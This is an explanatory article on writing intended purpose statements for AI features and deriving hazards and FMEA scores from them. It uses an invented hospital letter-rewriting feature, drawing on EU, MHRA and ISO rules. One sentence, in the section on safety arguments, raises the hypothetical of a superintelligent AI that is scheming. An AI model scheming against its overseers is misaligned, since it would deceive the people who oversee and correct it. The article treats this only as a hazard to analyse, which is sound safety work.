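# Specifying the intended purpose of AI features as a basis for safety analysis

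## What an intended purpose statement is, and why safety analysis starts from it

An intended purpose statement (purpose statement for short) is a written description of what a product is for: who uses it, on what inputs, under what conditions, and what they do with its output. Makers of medical devices have written such statements for decades because regulators judge their products by them. The European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes as risk-based rules for specific uses of AI, applies the idea to AI systems in general. Engineers also use the statement as the starting point for safety analysis, the work of finding out how a product could hurt someone and how likely that is.

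A hospital's patient app might have a button that shortens a clinic letter to a few plain sentences. The button is an AI feature, meaning a function inside a product that uses AI for one stated task. The patient could instead paste the letter into ChatGPT or Claude, which are general-purpose chatbots, meaning conversational systems offered for open-ended use, and ask what it means. The same language model might write both summaries, and they might match word for word. But the app's supplier has stated that the button shortens clinic letters for patients, so anyone can check whether it does, while the chatbot's provider has made no statement about clinic letters in particular.

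The setting can also change the result of a safety test. *SAGE* (2025), a framework for evaluating language models, gives the example of a self-harm test whose result can differ between a plain chatbot and a cooking assistant. *OffTopicEval* (2025) argues that most safety work looks at generic harms, while businesses need to know whether a model is safe for their own use case. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and operates tools. It classifies agents as general-purpose or domain-specific by the range of tasks they support, and argues that the two types raise different safety considerations.

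### Where the purpose is found

*The Medical Devices Regulations 2002*, a UK statutory instrument, define the intended purpose of most devices as the use the manufacturer intends according to the data on the label, in the instructions for use and/or in the promotional materials. The definition for active implantable devices, such as pacemakers, is narrower because it relies only on the instructions and also requires the device to be suited to the use.

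The AI Act's wording is close to this. Point 12 of the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines the intended purpose as the use for which the provider intends an AI system, "including the specific context and conditions of use". The provider specifies that use in the instructions, in promotional or sales materials and statements, and in the technical documentation. "Intended use" means the same as "intended purpose", and many documents use both terms.

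All these definitions rely on documents that an outsider can read, so what the developers privately had in mind does not settle the purpose. In *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software* (2023), the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) tells software makers to read the purpose as an objective observer would, taking the label, instructions, promotional materials and technical documentation together. If a supplier calls the letter button a convenience in the instructions but promises in an advertisement that patients will "never miss an instruction again", an objective observer could reasonably conclude that catching instructions is part of the purpose. The supplier would then have to show that the button catches them. The rule also stops a supplier from claiming, after an accident, a narrower purpose than the one it advertised.

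### The terms of a safety analysis

Most of the vocabulary comes from ISO 14971, the International Organization for Standardization's risk-management standard for medical devices. Its third edition (ISO, 2019) defines harm, hazard, risk and reasonably foreseeable misuse. A software engineering standard has a more useful definition of "failure", which Khlaaf (2023) adopts for AI in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. The examples below all concern the letter button.

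| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment | A patient bleeds heavily during an operation |
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | A summary that leaves out the instruction to stop taking a blood thinner |
| Risk | The probability of a harm combined with its severity | Such bleeding is rare, but it can kill |
| Failure | Inability to perform a required function within specified limits | The purpose statement requires every dated instruction, and the summary omits one |
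| Reasonably foreseeable misuse | Use that the manufacturer did not intend but that readily predictable human behaviour can produce | A patient photographs a medicine leaflet and takes the dose from the summary |

Some of these meanings have widened. The first edition of the standard, ISO (2000), referred to "physical injury"; the 2019 text drops "physical". The AI Act goes further for the systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 9* page lists risks to "health, safety or fundamental rights", so a CV-sorting tool that rejects applicants because of their sex poses a risk even though it injures nobody.

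"Misuse" is a slightly unfortunate word because it suggests malice. ISO notes in the 2019 edition that misuse can be intentional or unintentional, and that the people involved may be lay users or professionals. Unlike the medical standard, the AI Act's definition in Article 3(13) also mentions interaction with other systems, including other AI systems, as a source of misuse. An example would be an AI assistant that opens the patient's app and feeds it letters from an insurer.

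Failure and hazard are easy to confuse, but a product can fail harmlessly, and it can also hurt someone while doing exactly what its makers promised. If the summary gets the name of the ward wrong, the patient may still find the way. But the letter button might condense a specialist's careful page into one accurate sentence announcing a cancer diagnosis, which the patient then reads alone at midnight. ISO 21448, a car engineering standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", addresses such hazards. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) explains that the standard covers unreasonable risk from performance limits, functional insufficiencies or foreseeable misuse, even when no system failure has occurred.

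Khlaaf argues that AI developers have tended to treat a system as safe once it does what they meant it to do, whereas safety engineers ask what harm the intention itself could cause. In her example, an automated car is required to take the correct lane for an approaching turn. A safety requirement then limits how it may do so. The car must not cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. An engineer can write that limit only after someone has specified the manoeuvre.

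### From device law to cars and AI

The concept is older than modern AI. According to the explanatory note to *The Medical Devices Regulations 2002*, the UK rules implemented three European directives from 1990, 1993 and 1998. In this body of law, intended purpose determines whether a product counts as a medical device. Software falls under the rules when its manufacturer intends it for diagnosis, treatment or another listed medical purpose.

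The risk management standard ISO 14971 then made describing the intended use part of the first step in a procedure. A forerunner published in 1998 covered only risk analysis. The full standard followed in 2000 and had thirteen steps. In Step 1, the manufacturer describes the intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse, and lists every characteristic that could affect safety, with its limits where appropriate. The manufacturer then identifies hazards in Step 2 and estimates the risk from each in Step 3. Later steps cover risk evaluation, control measures and the collection of experience after sale. The 2019 edition keeps this order and defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", a phrase the first edition used but left undefined.

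Engineers of automated driving use a related concept, the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of conditions under which an automated function is designed to work properly. The *OpenODD Concept Paper* from ASAM, a car industry standards body, gives two examples. A low-speed shuttle's ODD may include set urban routes with pedestrians and cyclists, while a motorway driving system's ODD may include only a four-lane divided motorway in dry conditions.

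A stated domain appeals to engineers because it makes testing finite. For carmakers, the variety of situations at higher levels of automation outgrows any test programme, a problem the field calls the "billion-miles" challenge. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, argue that a clearly bounded domain narrows the scenarios to those that matter and can substantially reduce physical testing. They write the domain in code. Their template accepts a lane width only within a set range, and it has no default for the side of the road traffic drives on, so an engineer must choose left or right before the domain is complete. An engineer describing the domain in prose could quite easily leave such details out.

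An operational design domain (ODD) is narrower than a purpose statement because it covers the operating conditions and leaves the task mostly implicit. This causes few problems for cars, since everybody knows that the task is to drive. But it is not at all obvious what a reader will do after reading a text summary, so the purpose statement has to specify it.

The ODD has since become part of international rules. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that a UN forum had adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft from March, lists what a manufacturer must describe: geographic limits, road type and condition, speed limits, weather, lighting, and other traffic.

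In 2023, Khlaaf proposed extending the ODD from cars to all kinds of AI systems. Her version replaces road types and weather with the application domain, the people involved and their roles, the interfaces and data through which harm could arise, the protected characteristics of those affected, and the organisation's assets. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets, and she argues that each intended use of a model likewise needs its own risk assessment. Without such boundaries, she argues, the number of applications makes the risk of a general model intractable to evaluate.

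The AI Act sets out a procedure much like the one in the medical standard. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to identify the risks of using the system for its intended purpose, then to estimate and evaluate the risks of both that use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Providers must also test the system before it goes on the market, against predefined metrics and probabilistic thresholds that suit the intended purpose.

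### What the statement fixes

A purpose statement fixes three things on which all later analysis depends: which inputs and users count, what a correct output is, and what somebody does with that output. (Guidance for medical software divides the statement itself into four elements, which cut across these.)

An analyst cannot give a product's failure rate until the purpose statement settles which uses count, because the rate is the number of failures divided by the number of those uses. In a hypothetical trial of the letter button on 1,000 letters, 900 are printed and 100 are handwritten. The button omits an instruction from 9 of the printed letters and 41 of the handwritten ones. The failure rate is 9 in 900, or 1%, if the purpose statement covers only printed letters, but 50 in 1,000, or 5%, if it covers all clinic letters.

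The definition of a correct output changes how many failures are counted in the numerator. Suppose another 27 summaries of printed letters contain every instruction but omit the clinic's telephone number. If the intended purpose statement requires "all dated instructions", these count as successes and the failure rate for printed letters stays at 1%. If it also requires contact details, they count as failures and the rate rises to 4%. Correctness also depends on the user. "Withhold anticoagulation for five days" is a good summary for a nurse but a poor one for most patients.

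How people use the output doesn't change how often the summary fails, but it determines how much each failure matters. Suppose a summary omits an instruction to stop taking a blood thinner before an operation. If a nurse reads the whole letter anyway and uses the summary only to sort the post, the omission delays the nurse by a few seconds. A patient who acts on the summary alone may go into the operation with the blood thinner still in their body. The risks are very different, even if the failure rate is 1% in both settings.

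Regulators have written much of this reasoning into their rules. Article 3(18) of the AI Act defines the performance of an AI system as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so in EU law a performance figure has meaning only in relation to a purpose. MHRA describes the intended purpose as a "boundary condition" on the essential requirements that a device must meet, and warns that an ambiguous one makes it harder to provide sufficient clinical evidence. Its rule of thumb is to ask whether the purpose makes testable claims about performance. If the statement does not fully specify the patient population, the agency assumes the largest possible one unless there is evidence to the contrary, and the manufacturer must then show that the product is safe and effective across all of it. By the same reasoning, a supplier in the trial above that did not mention handwriting should expect the 5%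 figure.

An intended purpose statement describes the product working as promised, which the analyst needs in order to ask whom it could hurt even when it works. Starting from the statement would repeat the mistake Khlaaf describes, tying safety to what the developer intended, if the analysis stopped at failures. The analyst also needs the statement to assess misuse. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, a 2025 paper on AI in high-stakes settings, has the analyst ask whether the user means to use the output as the designer intended, because people easily use AI systems beyond their intended scope, where significant failures can occur. The analyst can't answer that question if the designer never wrote the intention down.

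Safety engineers outside medicine work in the same order. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), on safety arguments for the most advanced AI models, states that safety management always begins by scoping the system and its context and identifying hazards. It finds that, for these models, it is currently unclear which hazardous events an analyst should identify. For example, a badly specified goal is a well-established hazard, but the paper raises the question of whether it is a hazard in every system or only in a superintelligent system that is also scheming. The letter button is easier to start analysing because the analyst knows the kind of document and the reader, and can look for a dropped instruction.

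## Writing the statement: its parts and how precise they must be

MHRA's 2023 guidance for makers of medical software divides a purpose statement into four elements: the product's structure and function, its intended population, its users, and the environment they use it in. The agency wants a first version early in the design phase and expects the manufacturer to revise it as evidence comes in. None of the four elements is specific to medicine, so a team can use them for any AI feature.

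### The four elements

The MHRA wants the structure and function described as a process, covering what goes into the product, what comes out, and what the user then does. A reader should be able to see where the product fits in a patient's care and how to check that it works there. A description like "AI-powered letter assistant" gives none of this information.

The population is the people whose care the product affects, and the users are the people who operate it. These are often the same people for a patient's app, but not for an eye scanner. The manufacturer must consider whether age or another characteristic changes safety or performance enough to justify splitting the population into groups, and must name any group it excludes. The statement gives the users' roles, and also their qualifications, training and experience where safe use depends on these. If several kinds of staff might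 use the product, the manufacturer ranks them as primary, secondary and tertiary users.

The environment includes the virtual surroundings as well as the room, so the statement covers the hardware and other software the product depends on. MHRA cautions that a manufacturer relying on past records has to show that they are still relevant to current practice. This could be difficult if hospitals have since replaced their scanners.

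While drafting the statement, the manufacturer also documents reasonably foreseeable misuse. These scenarios stay in the supporting files, but they should influence how the manufacturer words the four elements.

### Turning a vague sentence into a testable one

MHRA's main example is an invented product for detecting diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes. In its first draft, the manufacturer gives the purpose as "monitoring disease progression in patients with diabetes" so as to alert users when a patient needs referral for treatment.

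MHRA objects that "patients with diabetes" is far too broad. The manufacturer trained its model only on people aged 40 to 70 with type 2 diabetes and never showed that it works for anyone else, so the statement should name that group and exclude people with type 1. The product may also suit only the early stages of the disease. The draft doesn't identify the users either. A community optometrist deciding whether to refer a patient does a different job from a hospital consultant deciding on treatment, and evidence from one setting may not hold in the other.

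In the expanded version, trained optometrists use the software to help identify stage 1 retinopathy in adults aged 40 to 70 with confirmed type 2 diabetes. This version also lists the compatible scanners and their operating systems. The claimed sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the software flags, is at least 97%. The claimed specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the software clears, is at least 88%. In a study of 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have stage 1 retinopathy, the software meets both claims if it flags at least 194 of the 200 and clears at least 704 of the other 800, leaving sampling error aside.

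A researcher could take most of that study's design from the statement, including whom to recruit, who operates the scanner and what score counts as a pass. The first draft contains almost none of this. The task has changed too. Testing a claim about monitoring progression requires scanning the same eyes repeatedly over months or years, whereas testing a claim about identifying stage 1 disease requires only one examination per patient.

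Even the expanded version does not quite meet MHRA's own criteria. It does not state where the optometrist works or what they do after a positive result, and the reader has to infer that type 1 diabetes is excluded.

### The test, the widest reading and four common faults

MHRA's rule of thumb is that an intended purpose is probably inappropriate if the manufacturer could not assemble clinical evidence or run a trial to show adequate performance. For example, "Helps patients feel in control of their care" would fail this test unless the manufacturer also specified how to measure control and how much of it to expect.

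MHRA also assumes the largest population the wording allows, so "patients with diabetes" includes a nine-year-old with type 1, and the trial has to include children. Manufacturers sometimes keep a purpose broad because they haven't settled their clinical or commercial plans. MHRA acknowledges this but still prefers a specific purpose, which the manufacturer can widen later as evidence becomes available.

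Vagueness is one of the four faults that the agency sees most often. A statement can be vague about the population, but it is also vague if it leaves out how the output should influence a clinical decision, or if it lists several kinds of user without explaining how their use differs.

A multi-purpose product can be hard to assess even when each of its parts has a precise purpose, because no sensible trial could assess them all together. MHRA describes software that reads electronic health records and feeds several modules, including one that predicts deterioration from sepsis and another that predicts the risk of cardiac arrest. The manufacturer sells the modules as a single triage product, so it needs evidence for each one, however good the sepsis results are.

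Function creep arises after the first statement is finished, when updates add functions until the purpose and its evidence no longer fit. The remaining fault is a clear, single purpose that the evidence doesn't support. MHRA warns that retrospective data alone often cannot support a whole purpose, because nobody collected the data for that purpose.

### The gall bladder case

MHRA illustrates this last fault with a case study of software that helps general practitioners (GPs) detect suspected gall bladder cancer on ultrasound. The GP outlines the gall bladder on the screen, the software reports its dimensions, shape and density, and the GP decides whether cancer is present. The statement, which MHRA calls suitable, covers adults aged 18 to 70 and excludes pregnant women and people who have had part of the bowel removed.

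The clinical evidence came from a different setting. Specialist radiographers had done all the scans at one UK centre of excellence, using a single type of ultrasound system. The patients were aged 43 to 79, and more than 80% were women. The manufacturer had not tested whether GPs could use the software, or whether it worked with the scanners more common in community clinics.

So the manufacturer had no data for anyone aged 18 to 42, nearly half of the age range it claimed, and no scans made by the kind of user it named. It had to run a clinical investigation with GPs and change the age range to 45 to 75. The new upper limit is five years higher because the data already supported older patients. Authorisation came after a two-year delay, and the manufacturer planned a further study to extend the product to younger adults. The revised statement still covers men, but MHRA's account includes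 no remedy for the shortage of men in the data.

Much of this was avoidable, because a manufacturer can find such gaps in an afternoon, well before submission, by comparing each clause of its draft statement with the matching column of its dataset.

### What other templates add

Other organisations' templates have similar parts but treat the output and the exclusions differently. *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), from IMDRF, an international forum of device regulators, has seven elements. Three match MHRA's population, users and environment. The others are the medical purpose, the disease or condition, the contraindications (circumstances in which nobody should use the product) and the software's function. An appendix arranges the seven elements as a fill-in-the-blank paragraph, and the last blank is for how the output contributes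 to the final healthcare decision or action.

That blank deserves the most care, because the same output can be used in very different ways. IMDRF treats two otherwise identical products as distinct devices if their contexts of use differ. It also suggests giving the software's degree of autonomy in a fuller description that accompanies the statement. For example, software that filters out normal findings by itself and passes only abnormal ones to a clinician is "conditionally autonomous". A reader who knew only its inputs and outputs might miss that nobody looks at the normal findings.

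Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022), which is for AI systems of any kind, defines intended uses as those that the team is "designing and testing for". Much like MHRA's test, this definition ties the purpose to evidence. The team states the user, task and place for each intended use and repeats the assessment for each one. Microsoft distinguishes uses from features, so a summarising button that serves both patients at home and nurses on a ward is one feature with two intended uses and needs two assessments.

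Microsoft's template also has separate boxes for restricted uses, which a law or internal policy limits, for unsupported uses, which the team did not design for or evaluate, and for known limitations. These call for different responses, because a team can block an unsupported use but a limitation affects people using the product properly. Teams still tend to put them all into one disclaimer. The template also has room for plans. Callaghan Innovation's *Microsoft Responsible AI Standard v2*, a copy filled in by a New Zealand innovation agency, describes a first release on the agency's website as a public pilot and lists fluent spoken Māori for later.

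The final draft of *AI system impact assessment* (ISO/IEC 42005, 2025) similarly distinguishes unintended uses, for which the system was not designed, from restricted uses, which laws, organisational policies or contracts constrain. A use can therefore be both intended and restricted. The draft advises organisations to consider a new assessment when the intended use or the users change, and to carry it out before making the change. The standard, published in May 2025, has separate clauses for purpose, intended uses and unintended uses.

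The *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in 2023 and is now revising, is voluntary and much looser. In the part called *Map*, organisations document the intended purpose, users' expectations and the assumptions behind the purpose. Recording the assumptions is useful because a precise statement can still depend on something that nobody wrote down, such as patients having the original letter in front of them. The framework also adopts a definition of validation as objective evidence that a system meets the requirements "for a specific intended use or application", which means that nobody can validate a system that has no specific use.

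In education, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), which sets product safety standards for schools and colleges in England, begins with the product's intended purpose. The previous version, *Generative AI* (2025), went straight from its introduction to the filtering of harmful content. Suppliers now have to state the intended purpose and use cases, with information such as the learners' ages, any special educational needs, and the subject. They also have to review the purpose whenever they add or modify features, and have sufficient evidence that the product satisfies it.

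The Department for Education lists eight categories of use case, including assessment, writing aids and "digital assistant", and suppliers choose all that apply. The choice affects which standards apply, since some cover only learner-facing products. But the categories are coarse. A chemistry tutor for 14-year-olds and a chatbot that answers anything could both count as digital assistants, and a supplier that selects six categories comes close to the multi-purpose fault MHRA describes. The categories are a reasonable way to sort products, but a tester would still need a sentence describing the product itself.

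### A complete example

Plain Letter is an invented feature of a hospital's patient portal, and a stricter relative of the letter button. Its developers' first draft reads: "Plain Letter uses AI to help patients understand their hospital letters." This leaves open which patients and which letters it means, and "help" could include answering questions. The finished statement is longer:

> Plain Letter rewrites one hospital discharge letter in plain English. It is for patients aged 18 or over who read their own letter in the hospital's patient portal, at home, without a clinician present. They need no training. The input is a single typed letter in English that a hospital doctor has signed. Plain Letter uses no other part of the patient's record. The output is a text of at most 250 words. It gives the reason for the stay; every medicine that the letter starts, stops or changes, with the dose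 as written; every appointment or test, with its date; and every warning sign that the letter lists. The rewrite adds nothing to the letter. If this content does not fit into 250 words, the portal shows the original letter alone. The patient reads the rewrite beside the original, to understand what happened in hospital and what to do next. The original letter remains the hospital's instruction. Plain Letter does not answer questions or give advice on symptoms. It does not process letters from children's, maternity or psychiatric services.

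Each added clause settles something that the first draft left to the reader.

| Clause | What it settles |
|---|---|
| One letter | Plain Letter never merges two letters that give different doses |
| Signed by a hospital doctor | Patients do not see a rewrite of a draft that the doctor may still correct |
| Aged 18 or over, own letter | The patient is also the user, so a daughter reading her father's letter is outside the purpose |
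| At home, without a clinician | Testers cannot assume that a nurse will catch a mistake |
| Every medicine, with the dose as written | A tester can mark the rewrite against the letter, item by item |
| Adds nothing to the letter | A true but extra warning about side effects counts as a failure |
| Beside the original | The portal must display both texts |
| Does not answer questions | The screen has no box for typing a reply |

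Writing out the clauses also revealed that the word limit could conflict with the promise of completeness. A patient might leave hospital with 16 changes of medicine. At 12 words each, these would take up 192 of the 250 words, leaving 58 for appointments and everything else. The developers could have dropped the limit or allowed omissions, but they chose to show only the original letter when a complete rewrite would not fit. This is the safest option for accuracy, but it means that some of the patients with the most complicated instructions don't get a rewrite.

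The ban on advice about symptoms also needed some thought. If the doctor wrote "call the ward if the wound weeps", Plain Letter repeats it as a listed warning sign. It doesn't explain what a weeping wound might mean, or add a warning about fever that the doctor left out.

"Plain English" is the weakest remaining phrase because it has no measure. The statement also lacks a performance figure like the one in the retinopathy example. The developers cannot sensibly choose a figure until they have worked out which errors could hurt a patient, so they should treat the statement as a first version.

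Developers might not be legally required to write an intended purpose statement. The NHS's *Writing the intended purpose statement for software medical devices* (2023) notes that a digital technology doesn't need one if it is not a medical device. It still recommends considering one early, because later changes may turn the product into a medical device.

### What precision costs

The most obvious drawback of a narrow statement is a smaller market. Suppose a hospital issues 1,000 discharge letters a week, 300 of them from children's, maternity and psychiatric services. If the statement excludes those services, Plain Letter loses 30% of its possible uses there. Some patients lose out too. Those missing from a developer's data are often the first to be excluded by a careful statement, and in the gall bladder case adults under 45 had to wait for another study.

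A more detailed statement is also harder to change. For a medical device, the NHS guidance requires the manufacturer's approved body (an organisation that assesses devices before sale) to review changes to the purpose statement. The more the statement specifies, the more often an ordinary product decision is likely to require a change to it.

Somebody also has to enforce the exclusions. The portal can check a patient's date of birth and the department that issued a letter, so those exclusions are fairly easy to enforce. But if the check stops 98% of the 300 excluded letters each week, 6 still get through, and the developers have no evidence about how Plain Letter handles them. Excluding by department also misses cases. A letter from a general medical ward about a patient's overdose would pass, even though it may raise the same concerns that led the developers to exclude psychiatry.

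Some exclusions depend entirely on the user. The portal cannot detect whether the reader is the patient or a daughter with the password, and many patients will probably skip the original letter however prominently it is displayed. Excellent results from a trial in which 500 patients read both texts might therefore apply to few of the people who later use the feature. Precision makes this problem worse in one respect, because a detailed statement backed by a good trial looks more trustworthy than a vague one.

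Producers can also be tempted to exclude whatever is difficult. In *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), which proposes a standard format for documenting AI systems, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues recall their earlier proposal to add an "intent and scope" entry to the documents that accompany models. The intent describes users and use cases, while the scope excludes known issues that the producer has no intention or ability to resolve. This helps buyers learn what the product won't do, but the excluded issues remain, and patients rarely read such documents.

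MHRA advises manufacturers who are unsure whether they have given enough detail that being more specific is generally simpler and safer. That seems right for anything the product can check, and for groups about whom the developers have no evidence. It is much less convincing for behaviour that the developers can predict but can't prevent. If they expect relatives to read the letters, they would do better to include relatives in the statement and test with them than to write a statement that excludes them.

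## From the statement to a list of failures and hazards

To find out what could go wrong with Plain Letter, an analyst splits its purpose statement into clauses, then works out how the feature could violate each one and who each violation could hurt. This gives most of the hazard list, and three established engineering methods help find the rest.

### Five questions for each clause

The Plain Letter statement has about sixteen clauses when split finely, such as "a single typed letter in English" or "every appointment or test, with its date". For each clause, the analyst asks whether the feature could omit something, add something or alter something, and whether the result could reach the wrong person or arrive at the wrong time. These five questions make about 80 combinations to check. Many don't apply, since a word limit cannot reach the wrong person, for example, but the analyst can dismiss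 those in seconds.

The clause about medicines yields the most failures. Suppose a letter tells a patient with a bleeding stomach ulcer to stop taking ibuprofen. The rewrite could leave out this instruction, add a painkiller that the doctor never mentioned, or turn "stop" into "start". The portal could also show the rewrite to another patient, or show it a week late.

Researchers who check AI-written medical text sort errors in a similar way. *A multi-agent large language model (LLM) platform for structured medical anamnesis* evaluates software for taking medical histories and uses five failure modes. Omission and unsupported addition match the first two questions. The other three are specific kinds of "altered": a stronger interpretation than the facts support, a positive finding swapped with a negative one, and information filed under the wrong heading. All five concern the text, but Plain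 Letter also includes a portal that delivers it, so its analyst also needs the questions about person and time.

### From failure to harm

The analyst next traces what the reader does with the faulty output. The rewrite lists other changes but omits the instruction to stop ibuprofen. The patient with the ulcer still has some at home and takes a tablet for back pain, and the ulcer bleeds again.

Each link in this chain has its own probability. Suppose that 100 of the 700 letters a week that Plain Letter may rewrite for the hospital in the earlier example tell the patient to stop a medicine, and that the rewrite omits this instruction in 1 case out of 100. One patient a week then receives a dangerous rewrite. If one in five of these patients ignores the original letter, and one in twenty of those comes to harm, the hospital should expect about one injury every two years. The omission rate describes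 the model, but the other two rates depend on how patients read and on what the medicine does, so testing the model alone is not enough to estimate the risk.

The table below applies the same reasoning to eight cases. The ratings are first guesses, like those a developer, a pharmacist and a ward doctor might agree on in a meeting. The probability given is for the harm, which is less likely than the failure.

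| Clause | What happens | Harm | Severity | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every medicine the letter stops | Omitted: "stop ibuprofen" is missing | The patient's ulcer bleeds again | High | Medium |
| Dose as written | Added: the letter restarts methotrexate "at the usual dose" and the rewrite gives 10 mg a day | The patient takes a weekly medicine daily, which can be fatal | High | Low |
| Every medicine the letter changes | Altered: "reduce to 2.5 mg" becomes "reduce by 2.5 mg" | A patient on 10 mg of a heart medicine takes 7.5 mg and faints | Medium | Medium |
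| Every appointment, with its date | Altered: 06/05, meaning 6 May, becomes 5 June | The patient misses a scan and starts treatment late | Medium | Medium |
| Every warning sign | Omitted: "call the ward if the wound weeps" is missing | The patient seeks help late for an infection | High | Low |
| The patient's own letter | Wrong person: the portal shows another patient's rewrite | The patient follows somebody else's instructions, and the other patient loses privacy | High | Low |
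| Signed by a hospital doctor | Wrong time: the doctor corrects the letter, but the portal keeps the old rewrite | The patient takes the dose that the doctor withdrew | High | Medium |
| Dose as written | No failure: the doctor typed 100 mg instead of 10 mg, and the rewrite repeats it | The patient takes ten times the right dose | High | Low |

The row about the corrected letter shows a gap in the statement, which requires a signature but does not cover letters that a doctor signs twice. The developers should fix the statement before they continue.

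Published evidence can improve some of the guesses. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' records. When they found inaccuracies, they reported missing or confusing information more often than invented information. One invented detail was potentially serious, because a patient's heart valve narrowing was "moderate" in the record but "severe" in the summary. The true share of omissions may be higher, since readers are less likely to notice missing information than a strange sentence.

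*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* covered 100 emergency visits and also found omissions and inventions, but the errors had a low potential for harm on average. The low average is reassuring about the typical error but much less so about the methotrexate row, because one fatal error among many trivial ones barely changes an average. *Large language models in healthcare*, a review, notes that leaving out a contraindication may be as harmful as making something up. The record and emergency summaries were also intended for clinicians, who are better able than patients to spot an odd dose.

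*Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, the evidence closest to Plain Letter, examined AI-written discharge instructions and identified omission and hallucination as the errors of most concern. It did not estimate how common they were because errors were hard to label reliably. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, a review of the field, found that only six studies (20%) analysed failures. Plain Letter's developers will therefore have to measure most of their probabilities themselves.

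### Misuse next to the exclusions

The statement's limits and exclusions are a good guide to foreseeable misuse, because developers rarely exclude something that nobody would do. The analyst writes the likely misuse next to each limit or exclusion.

| Limit or exclusion | Foreseeable misuse | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's own letter | A daughter fills her father's pill box from his rewrite | He gets the wrong tablets if the rewrite is incomplete |
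| Read beside the original | A patient shows a pharmacist a screenshot of the rewrite alone | The pharmacist misses a kidney problem mentioned only in the original |
| No advice on symptoms | A patient with a fever finds no fever among the warning signs and decides to wait | A serious infection goes untreated overnight |
| No other part of the record | A patient takes the list of changes for a complete list and stops everything else | A patient with epilepsy has a seizure |

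In the last two rows, the rewrite may be perfect, but these cases still belong on the hazard list with their own ratings because excluding them in the statement does not reduce their severity.

### Scoring the failures with FMEA

Engineers have used failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) since the 1940s. Analysts list the functions of a component or the steps of a process, then the ways each could go wrong, as *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) describes. The derivation above is essentially an FMEA that treats each clause as a function.

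FMEA adds a third rating to severity and occurrence, for how hard a failure is to detect. Analysts usually score each from 1 to 10 and multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) bases its occurrence scores on how often a failure happens, from under 0.01% of cases to over 5%. It bases its detectability scores on the chance that a failure goes unnoticed, from less than 1 in 10,000 to more than 1 in 5.

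The extra score makes a large difference for Plain Letter. Suppose that an omitted "stop" instruction scores 8 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 9 for lack of detectability, because a patient cannot see what is missing. The product is 288. A rewrite that breaks off partway through the same instruction might score 8, 4 and 2, which gives 64, because anybody can see that something is wrong. Multiplying the scores also means that a rare, often fatal failure with scores of 9, 2 and 5 ties at 90 with a constant nuisance that scores 2, 9 and 5. A sensible team therefore looks at every high-severity row, whatever its total.

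Khlaaf argued in 2023 that FMEA is the wrong tool for AI. The method came from hardware, where engineers know what each part should do and have measured how often it breaks at random. Software does not wear out. Its failures are systematic, meaning they have a definite cause in the design and recur until somebody changes it. If Plain Letter drops the last medicine whenever a list runs onto a second page, it will probably do so for nearly every such letter. The occurrence score then depends more on how many of the hospital's letters have such lists than on the feature itself. Khlaaf adds that a machine-learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns, and that analysing parts one by one misses failures that emerge from the whole system.

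People who use FMEA on AI have widened what counts as a failure mode. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) suggests an FMEA-like analysis that starts from the model's insufficiencies and looks for their causes, so it applies even when no part has broken. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes an "AI-FMEA" that also covers data, tools and organisations. Its failure modes include people trusting automation too much and staff not knowing whom to tell about a problem. It pairs failure modes with typical causes, observable signals and controls. *Towards Quality Management* reports that a machine-learning system fits into an FMEA very smoothly.

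A hospital case supports applying failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to the whole workflow. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, did this for the Radiation Planning Assistant, software that outlines organs and plans radiotherapy. The highest-scoring failure was a human one, in which staff assume that the software has done all the quality checks and skip their own. The experts gave it 8 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 9 for lack of detectability, which multiply to 360. An FMEA limited to components would have missed this failure.

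The replies are less convincing about the numbers. An analyst can write a systematic failure into an FMEA table, but its occurrence score may become wrong overnight if a ward adopts a new letter template. Khlaaf's alternative has a similar problem, since she also rates risk by severity and likelihood and acknowledges that determining the likelihood of AI failures is an open problem. She also accepts FMEA for component defects within a broader framework. For a feature like Plain Letter, it seems reasonable to use FMEA to build and sort the list, and to treat the occurrence scores as guesses until the developers have tested the feature on real letters.

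### Harm from a feature that works

The last row of the hazard table illustrates Khlaaf's earlier point that meeting the intent does not make a system safe. The doctor types 100 mg instead of 10 mg, and Plain Letter reproduces the dose as written. A tester who compares the rewrite with the letter records a success. The patient may be in more danger than with the original letter, because the rewritten instruction is easier to follow.

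She makes the same point about "value alignment", the effort to make AI systems pursue human values. She treats alignment as a system requirement because it expresses what people want from the system, and meeting that requirement does not replace a hazard analysis. An FMEA that starts from violated clauses does not naturally cover harm from a feature that works as specified, so the analyst has to look for that harm separately.

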